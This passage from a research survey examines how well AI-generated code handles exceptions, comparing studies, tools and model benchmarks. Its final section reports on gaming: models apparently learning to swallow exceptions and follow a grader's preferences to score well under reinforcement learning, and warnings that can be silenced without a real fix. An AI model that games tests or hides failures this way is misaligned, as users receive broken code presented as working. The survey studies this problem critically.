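The differences between languages are mostly in which mistakes cause a crash. Common input functions in C and C++ skip blank space and carry on, so a program that has misread its input often prints a wrong answer instead of failing. Java and Rust parse more strictly and raise an error. In debug mode, Rust also checks for overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for its type. The models' Rust programs had 2,508 overflow failures, compared with 427 in the other three languages combined. C, C++ and Java usually continue with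 the wrong number, so the study missed any overflow there that didn't cause a crash later.

GPT-4.1-mini, which assigned the causes, seems to have missed many input errors in Rust. The researchers labelled 75 failing Rust programs by hand and put 28 (37%) in this category. The model found only 68% of those. Adjusting for its accuracy on this sample would raise the Rust share from 22% to about 31%, although the researchers report that such corrections did not change the overall trends.

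### CodeRabbit's comparison of pull requests

Contest problems and single functions leave out most of what a working program must handle. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 pull requests to open-source projects, 320 with signs of an AI co-author and 150 without. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. CodeRabbit lists missing null checks and missing early returns among these gaps.

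Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* reports the opposite, that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors". CodeRabbit sponsored the article, which is about the same study and refers to the company as "we". The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because it appears in a list of alarming problems with AI-written code, where extra checking would be out of place. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, which also covers the study, reports that the gaps nearly doubled and that null-pointer risks followed the same pattern. The Stack Overflow article also wrongly describes the 470 pull requests as 470 repositories.

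The AI pull requests had almost twice as many error-handling gaps as the human ones, but they also had more issues of nearly every kind. They averaged 10.83 issues each, 1.7 times the human average of 6.45, so the difference in error handling was only slightly larger than the difference overall. These rates are per pull request, so if the AI changes were longer, some of the difference comes from length.

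According to its press release, CodeRabbit compared the groups using Poisson rate ratios with 95% confidence intervals. This method assumes that issues occur independently, but the company found that pull requests with unusually many issues were much more common in the AI group. Such outliers make the true uncertainty larger than a Poisson interval indicates, especially with only 150 human pull requests.

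The labels are uncertain too. CodeRabbit looked for signs such as commit messages and the files that AI coding tools leave in a project, though Liu and colleagues had rejected such files as too imprecise. CodeRabbit acknowledges it cannot guarantee that only humans wrote the code in the human group. It also sells AI code review and recommends it at the end of its summary, so it benefits from a finding that AI-written code needs more review.

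### How one function can have both faults

A model that catches too much may still check too little, sometimes within the same few lines. Here the shop buys tea in crates, and the function works out the price of one packet:

```python
def packet_price(path, packets):
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            crate_price = float(file.read())
        return crate_price / packets
    except Exception:
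        return 0
```

For a crate that costs 36 and holds 12 packets, the function correctly returns 3. The table shows what happens when something is wrong:

| Problem | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The file is missing | `FileNotFoundError`, which the handler catches | 0 |
| `packets` is 0 | `ZeroDivisionError`, which the handler catches | 0 |
| `packets` is −12 | none | −3 |
| The file contains −36 | none | −3 |
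| The file contains the word `nan` | none | `nan`, Python's "not a number" value |

The handler is too broad for the first two problems and does not help with the other three. It runs only when Python raises an exception, and dividing 36 by −12 does not raise one.

Broad exception handlers and missing checks may both occur because the model lacks information about the program. It can wrap almost any code in a handler for `Exception` without identifying what might go wrong. A useful check, however, depends on which values make sense in that program and whether other code has already ruled out the rest.

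A study of more recent models is consistent with this explanation. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 243 failed repairs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The models were good at finding the faulty code but often fixed it only partially. Some failures became less likely when the prompt stated boundary conditions and other requirements that the tests had left hidden.

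There is less direct evidence that both faults occur together. The best evidence is Mao and colleagues' finding that ignored errors and uncaught exceptions each made up a larger share of the alerts in AI-generated code, but those are totals for many files and don't show whether the same functions had both. Li and colleagues examined conditions and `try` blocks in the same functions, and their models wrote too few conditions without writing extra handlers. However, those were small models completing single functions, while the large counts of broad catches come from agents that work on whole projects.

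When both faults are present, fixing one can leave the other in place or even hide the repair. Suppose a reviewer notices that `packets` could be negative and adds a check at the top of the `try` block:

```python
    try:
        if packets <= 0:
            raise ValueError("A crate must hold at least one packet")
```

The check works, but the handler below it catches the `ValueError` and returns 0, so the caller never sees the message. The check has to go outside the `try` block, or the handler has to go:

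```python
def packet_price(path, packets):
    if packets <= 0:
        raise ValueError("A crate must hold at least one packet")
    with open(path) as file:
        crate_price = float(file.read())
    if not crate_price >= 0:
        raise ValueError("A crate cannot have this price")
    return crate_price / packets
```

The second condition is written in an odd way because any comparison with `nan` is false, so `crate_price < 0` would let `nan` through. This version has no handler, and the caller receives an exception for every problem in the table. If the reviewer had only deleted the handler from the original function, Pylint's broad-catch warning would also have disappeared, but the shop could still have charged customers −3 for a packet of tea.

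## How well models write handlers, and what improves them

To write a good handler, a programmer has to identify which lines can fail, name the exceptions they can raise, decide which function should catch them and choose what the handler does. Models given only a plain prompt have done badly at most of these steps, by the standards researchers used. They do much better when given exact information about the possible failures, or tests that define the right response. General advice to be careful with exceptions helps less and may produce more bad handlers.

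Most of the evidence comes from three research systems that give a general-purpose model extra information about exceptions. *From Misuse to Mastery* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes KPC, which uses Java's official documentation to look up the exceptions each library method can throw. *Seeker* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name built around a catalogue of Java exceptions. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes CatchAll, which draws on the rest of the project and on handlers from other projects.

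| System | What the model receives | Test code | How the researchers score a handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPC | Documented exceptions and the conditions that trigger them | 3,079 small Java tasks | Review by a model and by people; automatically generated tests |
| Seeker | A catalogue of 433 exception types with advice on handling each | 750 Java snippets from real projects | Match with the original `try` block, exception type and text; review by a model |
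| CatchAll | Exceptions that programmers caught around the same calls, the chain of calls, and similar handlers | 1,000 handlers from Android apps, plus 100 with tests | Match with the original type, text and purpose; the project's tests |

Zhang and colleagues found that programmers and models overlook fragile lines, catch the wrong exceptions, and respond badly to the ones they catch. Their system, Seeker, divides exception handling among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Planner splits the code into units, the Detector marks lines that might fail, and the Predator searches a catalogue for the exceptions those lines could raise. The Ranker scores each exception by how likely it is and how well the catalogue's advice fits, and the Handler writes the new code.

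### Seeing which lines can fail

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, plain prompting found only 13% of the code that needed a handler. Seeker found 91% and also did far better on every other measure:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Seeker | Seeker without its catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile code found | 13% | 91% | 48% |
| `try` blocks in the right place | 9% | 81% | 41% |
| Exception types correct | 8% | 79% | 32% |
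| Similarity to the original text | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Handlers that a model reviewer approved | 24% | 92% | 46% |
| Automated score for coding standards | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The measure of how much fragile code a system finds doesn't penalize false alarms, so a system that wrapped every line in a `try` block would score 100%. The measure of `try` block placement does penalize them.

Ren and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 92 small Java tasks from the tutorial site Tutorialspoint and reviewed the code by hand. In 81 of the tasks (88%), ChatGPT left at least one possible exception unhandled.

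That standard is very strict, because it counts letting an exception pass to the caller as a fault. In the paper's main example, ChatGPT writes code that swaps two elements of a `Vector`, one of Java's list types, without checking that both positions exist. The version Ren and colleagues recommend checks the positions and throws an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` if one is out of range. But `Vector` already throws the same exception, so the caller gains little from the extra check.

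Stricter standards for code are less closely related to bugs. In a sample of 384 larger-scale test tasks, reviewers judged that 328 of ChatGPT's programs fell short of good practice, but EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests automatically, found only 31 bugs in the sampled programs.

### Naming the exception

*THROWBENCH* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025) tests whether models can predict which exception a program will raise. It uses 2,466 short programs, written in C#, Java, Python and Ruby, that people had submitted to programming contests. Most contain a bug that raises one of 37 types of exception, and a small share run correctly. The model receives the program, an input and a list of possible exceptions, and has to name the right one or answer that there is none. For example, one Python program raises an `AttributeError` because it calls `islower`, a string method, on a list.

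The best of the six models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 38.2%, and the worst, CodeLlama, had 19.0%. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of a model's answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the programs it gets right:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Qwen had a *P* of 40.8% and an *R* of 35.9%. In C#, it scored 73% on division by zero but 0% on null references, which often depend on what happened many lines earlier. It also had trouble telling which C# programs would fail, scoring only 24% on those that ran without an exception.

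All six models had between 7 and 34 billion parameters, and five ran in a compressed form, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Predicting what will go wrong with one particular input also differs from writing a handler, which requires knowing what can go wrong, for example when opening a file. Many of the exceptions come from bugs, like the misspelled `float` in the price function, and a handler should usually not catch those exceptions.

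Tao and colleagues' test is closer to real work. They removed the handlers from 1,000 pieces of Android code and checked whether a model named the same exception type as the original programmer. GPT-4o did so in 39.2% of cases with a plain prompt and 53.6% with CatchAll, their own system. With the same model, Seeker scored 34.8%, below the plain prompt and far below the 79% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Seeker's advantage evidently depends on the test, although Tao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system.

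They also published two scores with looser matching rules. If a broader type than the programmer's also counts as correct, GPT-4o's score with a plain prompt rises by 1.2 points, to 40.4%. If a narrower type counts instead, it rises by 15.9 points, to 55.1%. So GPT-4o named an exception narrower than the programmer's much more often than a broader one. This fits the Java results in which older models wrote fewer generic handlers than people did. The gap may partly reflect how broad the human handlers already were, since almost no type is broader than `Exception`.

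### Deciding where to catch it

Choosing which function should handle an exception is the step with the least evidence, because the systems' designers largely made that choice in advance. Zhang and colleagues treat a `try` block around the fragile code as best practice. They argue that if a method passes an exception upwards, some caller has to catch it eventually. That is true, but it doesn't show which function should catch it.

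Tao and colleagues give the model the code that belongs in the `try` block, so the model doesn't choose where to catch the exception. They also recommend catching exceptions as close to their source as is appropriate. In the shop's program, following this advice could mean putting the handler in the price function, which has no sensible value to return if the file is missing. The invoice function, two levels up, could withhold the invoice and report the reason.

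CatchAll collects information that would help a model decide where to put the `try` block. It traces the calls around each piece of code through an average of about seven levels and nearly six files. But it uses this trace to predict the exception and write the handler, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether a model could also use it to place the block better.

### Choosing what the handler does

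A model can catch the right exception and still swallow it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate Seeker with a Java method that trims a piece of text and prints it. In the finished version, if the text is null, a narrow handler prints "NullPointer" and the method returns normally. The catalogue's sample handler for file and network errors also prints a message and the trace, then lets the program continue. Zhang and colleagues present both handlers as robust code, but both swallow exceptions under the definition used here.

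Tao and colleagues score a handler's purpose separately from its wording. They label the actions each handler takes, such as logging, retrying, recovering, returning or rethrowing, then divide the number of actions the model's handler shares with the programmer's by the number that appear in either. If the programmer's handler logs the error and returns, and the model's only logs it, the score is one half. GPT-4o averaged 46.8% with a plain prompt and 60.1% with CatchAll.

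They also inserted the generated handlers into four Android apps and ran tests that trigger the exceptions. These are the results for the 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the underlying model except for Nexgen, an older neural network trained to write handlers:

| Method | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| KPC | 9 |
| Plain prompt | 13 |
| Nexgen | 14 |
| Seeker | 15 |
| RepoCoder | 25 |
| CatchAll | 29 |

CatchAll's lead over the plain prompt is substantial, but its lead over RepoCoder, a general method for retrieving relevant code from a project, is only four cases and could easily be chance. KPC did worse than no help. Tao and colleagues attribute this to KPC rethrowing every exception, when the apps' tests usually required some kind of recovery.

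In the example from the WordPress app, CatchAll produced a handler that recovers from the error. The app reads the text of a post through a chain of four methods, and the last one fails if the text field is missing. With a plain prompt, the model caught `Exception` and printed the trace. With CatchAll, it caught `RuntimeException` and fetched the post's content another way. `RuntimeException` is still very broad, but the fallback uses the user's own writing, which is much easier to defend than an invented default such as a price of zero.

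### The trouble with copying human handlers

Seeker and CatchAll both score a model's handler by how closely it matches the one a person wrote. Suppose the person wrote the version of the price function that catches `Exception`, logs the error and returns zero. A model that reproduces it gets full marks for type, text and purpose. If the model instead catches `FileNotFoundError`, adds a hint and raises it again, it fails an exact match on type and scores zero for purpose, because it shares no action with the original.

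This matters more because human handlers are often poor. Zhang and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, cite a finding that up to 62.91% of the handlers in open-source projects broke guidelines, for example by catching general exceptions. They argue that these handlers degrade models' training data. Zhang's and Tao's teams both chose popular, well-maintained projects for their tests, but de Pádua and Shang found poor handlers in such projects too.

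CatchAll's advice also reflects human habits, because it infers which exceptions a method can throw from the types programmers caught around calls to that method. If they often caught `Exception` around a call, `Exception` becomes one of the candidates the model can choose from.

Model reviews of exception handling can be more lenient than human ones. Ren and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its own programs handled all exceptions well, and it approved 34.3% of them, while human reviewers approved 14.6% of a sample. The researchers attribute the gap to ChatGPT's preference for general types such as `RuntimeException`, which the human reviewers counted as bad practice. Seeker's 92% approval rate also comes from a model, so a strict human reviewer might reject many of the approved handlers.

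### From a reminder to an exact condition

Before building KPC, Ren and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT more and more specific advice on the 92 tutorial tasks. The general version was simply "Please pay attention to potential exceptions." The next named the exception, and the most specific also stated the condition that triggers it. Each program received one label:

| Label | No advice | General reminder | Exception named | Exception and condition |
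|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete handling | 81 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Incorrect handling | 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Needless `try` block | 5 | 20 | 41 | 0 |
| Good practice | 2 | 14 | 47 | 89 |

The general reminder made ChatGPT handle more exceptions, but often badly. Incorrect handling rose from 4 programs to 23, and needless `try` blocks from 5 to 20. Some of this increase may come from the labelling, because a program with several faults counted only as incomplete. Once the reminder had fixed the missing handlers, the count could have included faults that were already there.

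Naming the exception in the prompt eliminated incorrect handling but doubled the number of needless `try` blocks again, to 41, because ChatGPT had the exception to catch but not the condition that causes it. When the prompt also included the condition, ChatGPT could write an ordinary `if` check. The 89 successes in the last column are a little less impressive than they look, because the prompt specified exactly the kind of check that the reviewers considered good practice.

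KPC automates this most specific kind of advice. It asks the model which library methods its program uses, looks up the exceptions they can throw, asks whether the program handles each one, and has the model rewrite the code until it handles them all. The human reviewers approved 380 of the 384 sampled programs, compared with 56 without KPC, and the number of bugs that EvoSuite found fell from 31 to 13. The drop in bugs is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' views of good style.

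Exact information about exceptions also mattered most in the other systems. When Zhang and colleagues removed the catalogue from Seeker, the share of correct exception types fell from 79% to 32%. When Tao and colleagues removed CatchAll's record of which calls raise which exceptions, the number of tests CatchAll passed fell from 29 to 9 out of 100, which was fewer than the plain prompt passed. CatchAll still passed 23 tests without the call traces and 21 without the patterns drawn from similar handlers.

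CatchAll did worse with one or five similar handlers as examples than with none, perhaps because a few unrepresentative ones misled the model. It needed at least ten to improve substantially, and Tao and colleagues settled on 20.

Tests can specify the right behaviour even more precisely than documentation. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the checks and `throw` statements from 304 Java methods and asked models to add code that would pass the projects' own tests. One test, for example, starts a fax service twice and passes only if the second start throws an exception. GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 82.7% of attempts when given only the method and its tests, and in 95.0% when also given details such as how to construct the exception and which lines the tests reached.

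Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 38% on ThrowBench, succeeded in 73.4% of attempts without those details and 85.9% with them. These tasks involve raising exceptions more than catching them, and the models may have seen some of the original methods in training. Even so, a model poor at predicting failures can evidently write the right check when a test specifies the failure. By contrast, Li and colleagues' RobGen, which only made `if` statements more likely, added many checks without solving more tasks.

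### Whether instructions are enough

Programmers often write standing instructions for coding agents in files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent is supposed to read before it starts. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied whether such instructions affect logging, which often happens inside exception handlers. They examined 4,550 pull requests from coding agents and 3,276 from people in 81 projects, and reported that agents failed to follow 67% of constructive logging requests.

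That figure seems to come from only 15 pull requests whose task descriptions mentioned logging, and the agents complied in five. If instruction files are included and requests to remove logs are excluded, the agents failed in 41 of 49 cases, or 84%. But 36 of those 49 cases involved standing instructions to add logs. An agent may never have read the file, and some of its changes may have needed no new logs. The agents also complied with all ten requests to remove temporary debugging output, but those requests all came from one project, and the agents may never have written any such output.

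Across all pull requests, agents changed logging in 14.8% of cases when they had logging instructions and in 20.8% when they did not. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instructions increased logging.

In exception handlers, agents mostly followed each project's logging practice without being told to. In 58.4% of the projects, the share of their log statements in `try` and `catch` blocks was nearly the same as for human programmers. They differed more in loops and conditions, where people log more of a program's normal progress. Ouatiti and colleagues did not check whether the handlers also re-raised the exception, so where the shares matched, agents and humans may both have logged exceptions and then swallowed them.

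Neither this study nor the one by Ren and colleagues tested a direct ban on broad catches. Such a rule is easier to follow than a request for good logging, because a model can check its own code for `except Exception`. It might work much better than a general reminder, but it could also lead the model to hide failures in other ways.

### Gains at equal cost

Comparing a complicated system with a plain prompt can overstate the system's advantage, because the system gets more attempts. KPC needed 2 to 28 rounds of checking and rewriting per task, and Seeker runs five agents. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, then retested some of the techniques with equal numbers of calls to the model. The retests covered maintainability, efficiency and security, not exception handling specifically.

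When models wrote code in a single call, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues that static analysers found, for every model. Complexity and model judges' scores hardly changed. Such instructions may still help in longer projects. Kadam cites SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Quality instructions reduced verbosity and structural decay at the start, but the code then deteriorated as quickly as it did without them.

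Generating several versions of a program and keeping the one that ranks best, partly on the analysers' results, did as well as most of the more elaborate techniques with 4, 8 or 16 calls. On measures that the ranking did not use, this simple method matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-correction, a separate reviewer agent and retrieval, each in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. In a test of 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, 51 appeared to improve on a single attempt. Only one clearly beat the simple method on the technique's main target, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than the simple method.

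Seeker's and KPC's gains could therefore come partly from extra attempts. Extra attempts are less likely to explain why specific information helped in Ren and colleagues' first experiment, where, without a long series of rewrites, a more detailed prompt did better than a general reminder.

Feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model was one of the few approaches that beat the simple alternative, but only on the analysers' own counts. Model judges gave the resulting code lower ratings on every model. It is easy to see how this could happen with exceptions. If Pylint objects to the broad catch in the price function, the model can replace it with this:

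```python
    except (OSError, ValueError) as err:
        logging.error("Could not read price: %s", err)
        return 0
```

The warning disappears, and the handler no longer hides a misspelled `float`, which is a real improvement. But a missing file still produces a price of zero. A short test, written here with the Python testing tool pytest, would reject the new version as well as the old one:

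```python
def test_missing_price_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_price("missing.txt")
```

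## Differences between models and between model versions

The published figures do not support ranking language models by how well their code handles exceptions. Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, has analysed Java code from more than a dozen models, but it reports only a few exception-handling smells for each. It reports more exception-handling bugs, but the models' ranking depends on whether bugs are counted per task or per line. The comparison of coding assistants on GitHub covers faults of every kind, not just exception handling.

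### A handful of cases per model

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models and ran the static analyser SonarQube on the answers. All three work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, and their paper recommends static analysis as a safeguard for AI-written code.

They report exception-handling smells as a share of each model's code smells. The share ranges from 0.02% for Llama 3.2 to 0.08% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which looks like a fourfold difference. But Llama's code had 4,638 smells in total and Claude's had 6,108, so the shares amount to one case and five cases. The table converts all the shares to approximate counts and does the same for a separate category of exception-handling bugs:

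| Model | Lines of code | Exception smells | Exception bugs | Exception bugs per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 3 | 71 | 190 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | 5 | 59 | 200 |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 3 | 47 | 220 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | 1 | 57 | 290 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 2 | 36 | 300 |

If two models equally prone to such cases had six between them, chance alone would produce a split of five to one or more uneven about 22% of the time. A gap that wide is even less surprising between the highest and lowest of five models. Sabra and colleagues say they did not aim to rank the models.

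The bug counts are large enough to compare, but the models' order depends on whether bugs are counted in total or per line of code. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most exception bugs on these tasks but the lowest rate per line, while OpenCoder had the fewest bugs and the highest rate. The category also covers rather specialised faults, such as throwing a new exception from a clean-up block or ignoring the signal for a Java thread to stop.

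### Why SonarQube found so few smells

The paper describes generic exceptions as a frequent smell, which is hard to reconcile with one to five cases per model. The appendix explains most of the contradiction. It lists no rules under exception handling. It puts the rule against throwing a general `Exception` (S112) under design, and the rules on nested `try` blocks and on handlers that only rethrow under other categories. SonarQube's main rule against broad catches, S2221, does not appear in the appendix, so the models may have written few broad catches or SonarQube may not have checked for them. Even if it did, S2221 allows broad catches around methods declared to throw a general `Exception`.

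Another reason is that 543 of the 4,442 tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Like the exercises that Santa Molison and colleagues used, these tasks rarely need an exception handler, so a model that habitually catches every exception can produce the same code as a model that handles exceptions carefully.

The remaining 3,900 or so come from ComplexCodeEval, a benchmark built from real open-source projects, and some of them involve files or connections. SonarQube found 54 resources that Claude Sonnet 4's code failed to close properly. But the models had to write code that compiled, apparently without the rest of the project, and they may have invented stand-ins for the missing parts. GPT-4o's code included 531 empty classes. An empty stand-in for a database never fails, so the code that uses it has no exceptions to handle.

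Unclosed resources, a form of missing error path, are better evidence of a difference between models. Llama's code had 50 and GPT-4o's had 25, in about the same amount of code. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but Llama may have opened more files and connections, which Sabra and colleagues did not count.

### What Sonar's later tests add

Sonar has since repeated the analysis for newer models. Sonar's *The coding personalities of Claude LLM models* reports that exception-handling smells make up 0.03% of the smells in code from GPT-5 in its "minimal" reasoning mode. Sonar separately reports that the model wrote 490,010 lines with 25.28 smells per thousand lines, so 0.03% is again about four cases.

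Sonar's *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code* warns that new models sometimes bring back generic exception handling "just to 'get by'". The accompanying figures cover issues of every kind, which rose from 26.08 per thousand lines for GPT-4o to 26.65 for GPT-5-minimal. Issues in the exception category rose from three to four while the amount of code more than doubled, so their rate per line fell.

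Sonar also publishes its results on a public leaderboard, but none of the leaderboard's five measures is specific to exceptions. Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline* lists them as correctness, complexity, security, reliability and maintainability. *New data on code quality*, Sarkar's post launching the leaderboard, gives rates for several kinds of bug but not for exception handling. The closest category is resource leaks, with 195 per million lines for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51 for GPT-5.1 High.

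Sonar's posts on individual models do include exception-handling bugs, though they have no category for smells such as broad catches. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, compare two OpenAI models, and Sonar (2026) compares Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, with Opus 4.8. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Lines of code | Exception bugs per million lines | Approximate number of bugs |
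|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 702,720 | 53 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750,198 | 52 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 391,456 | 66 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 916,813 | 32 | 29 |

Opus 5 had about three more exception bugs than Opus 4.8 on the same tasks, so the number to fix was about the same. Its rate per line fell by 52% because it wrote 2.3 times as much code. Sonar highlights this drop and considers it consistent with Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as good at verifying its own work, but cautions that dividing by lines makes a model look better if the extra code was unnecessary.

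The two GPT models also have practically the same results. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar call the change from 53 to 52 a slight improvement, but it corresponds to two more bugs in a somewhat larger body of code.

Comparisons across Sonar's posts are less reliable than those within one. In Sonar's *Claude Opus 4.7*, exception handling was the joint largest category of bug, at 131 per million lines. That is twice the rate for Opus 4.8, but Sonar refreshed its leaderboard between the two posts, so some of the difference could come from changes in measurement. The same caution applies to the much higher rates in the 2025 paper. The counts per model also fell, from 36–71 to 26–39, so newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but Sonar has changed some of its categories since then.

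Even one model can give different results at different settings. Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025) reports that the share of GPT-5's vulnerabilities caused by poor handling of input and output errors "skyrockets" from 30% in minimal reasoning mode to 44% in high mode. The published percentages imply about 18 cases out of 60 and 32 out of 73. High mode also produced 48% more code, so the rate of these vulnerabilities rose only from about 37 to 44 per million lines. Low mode had about the same rate as high mode, and medium mode had the lowest of the four.

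Sabra and colleagues list only one rule for this category, and it flags exceptions that escape from code answering web requests. The rule therefore detects missing handlers, and a model could satisfy it with a broad catch that suppresses every exception.

### Rates for coding assistants

Liu and colleagues, whose study of AI-authored commits on GitHub supplied the count of 41,374 broad catches, also compare the five assistants. Their rates cover all the rules they applied, including those on unused variables and security:

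| Assistant | Commits | Commits that introduced an issue | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

Each assistant ranks differently on the share of its commits that introduce an issue than on the average number of issues in those commits. Gemini's commits were the most likely to introduce an issue, but the ones that did averaged about nine issues each. Copilot's faulty commits were rarer and averaged about 17. Even the smallest group has more than 12,000 commits, so chance does not explain these differences.

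But the assistants did different work. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's median pull request was about eight times as large as Devin's. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude had only 2.2 times as many issues per commit as Devin. If commits differ in size as much as pull requests do, Claude's code has fewer issues per line than Devin's. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences may come from how and where people use the tools.

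The names also refer to products rather than models. Cursor and Copilot let users choose among models from several companies, so a Claude model may have written some of the code credited to Cursor. Separating the model versions would be hard even with the data Liu and colleagues released.

Paul and colleagues avoided that problem by giving four named models the same Java tasks. The excess of code smells over human reference solutions varied significantly by model, but most of it consisted of indentation errors, so it doesn't show how well the models handle exceptions.

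### How probable a model finds a broad catch

In *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tried to measure models' tendency to produce code smells directly, from the probabilities that a model assigns to code. They tested two small open models, CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B, on smelly Python code from popular GitHub projects. Broad catches were among the five highest-scoring smells of the 13 they tested.

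Velasco and colleagues did not let the models generate anything. They fed them existing functions and recorded how probable each model found every token, given the tokens before it. For each smell, they then averaged the probabilities over the tokens that Pylint had flagged:

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first flagged token and *n* is the number of flagged tokens. The researchers averaged this score over 100 examples of each smell and treated an average of 0.5 or higher as a sign that the model tends to produce that smell. The broad catch scored 0.80 for CodeLlama and 0.77 for Mistral. The margin of error is about 10%, so this gap is too small to show a difference between the two models.

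A score of 0.80 is an average of token probabilities, not the rate at which the model writes a broad catch. If the flagged code is `except Exception:` and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.95, the average is 0.80, but the probability of writing all three is their product, 0.45. Pylint attaches this warning to the exception type, so the flagged part may be only the word `Exception`. The score is then the probability that the model continues with `Exception` after the programmer has written `try`, the risky code and `except`.

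Even then, the programmer has made most of the decisions. The score does not show whether the model would have written a `try` block there at all. Every example also comes from code in which a person caught `Exception`, so the surrounding lines may make that choice more probable. The same model might assign `FileNotFoundError` just as high a probability in a function where the programmer caught that instead. Velasco and colleagues did not score clean handlers, so their result can't show that the models prefer broad ones.

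The score also depends on how predictable the code is in general. The lowest-scoring smell was names with non-English characters, at 0.24 and 0.20, and any particular unusual name is hard to guess. `Exception` is one of the most common words to follow `except` in Python, which could by itself explain a high score. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that further work is needed to show whether the score relates to the quality of model-generated code.

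### What a fair comparison would need

To compare models fairly, researchers would have to give them tasks in which operations can fail. For the shop, a task might be to download suppliers' prices, save them to a file and update the stock database. Each model should have access to the rest of the project, since the right handler often depends on what the callers expect. Every model should also start from the same copy of the project, because an agent may imitate the handlers already there.

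Comparisons should also use the same prompt and agent software. Agent software adds its own instructions and decides when the model runs tests or rereads its work, so comparing Claude in Claude Code with a GPT model in Cursor would test both the models and the tools. Researchers also need to record the exact model version and reasoning setting, because GPT-5's output varied so much between modes.

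One run per task cannot show how consistent a model is, because the same prompt can produce a narrow handler once and a broad one the next time. But repeated runs do not replace additional tasks, since handlers written for the same task tend to be similar. To distinguish reliably between a model that makes 30% of its handlers too broad and one that makes 40% too broad, researchers would need roughly 360 independent handlers from each, and more if the handlers resemble one another.

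A comparison of models should report, as its main result, the share of handlers that are too broad and the share that swallow exceptions. None of the comparisons above report these. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote the code should check a sample of the handlers, so that a justified broad catch, such as one in a server loop, isn't counted as a fault. Researchers should also make the download, the file operation and the database call fail in turn, and record whether the code reports each failure to its caller. Otherwise a model could rank first by writing two careful handlers and leaving every other failure unhandled.

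## Did reinforcement learning on coding tasks make it worse?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether reinforcement learning taught models to hide exceptions, though many programmers believe it did. The idea is plausible because some scoring rules give a better score to a program that swallows an exception than to one that crashes. In the closest experiment, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model's code increasingly followed the supposed preferences of its grader as training continued. That does not necessarily mean the model wrote more exception handlers, and the little evidence on handlers alone shows no clear increase.

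### The claim

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that language models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions". He suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, but said he did not know what AI companies were doing in that training. He jokingly asked people to sign a petition for better rewards, and in a follow-up he mocked the precautions an agent takes before dividing one number by another. One programmer replied that all the recent major models had the same habit. Another complained that earlier models swallowed exceptions, but welcomed the defensive style of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

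The first post received almost 7,000 likes, so many people recognise the habit, but the likes aren't evidence of what causes it. The usual argument is that it comes from training scored by tests, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A crash fails the test, the argument goes, so the model learns to avoid crashes, and the easiest way to do that is to catch every exception and return a fallback value.

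Parris, who built the AIRA scanner, instead blames training on human ratings of a model's answers. Parris's "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" is that raters penalise a program that crashes more heavily than one that runs to the end with a wrong result, so training on their ratings favours code that hides failures. If Parris is right, better tests would not fix the problem.

### When hiding a crash pays

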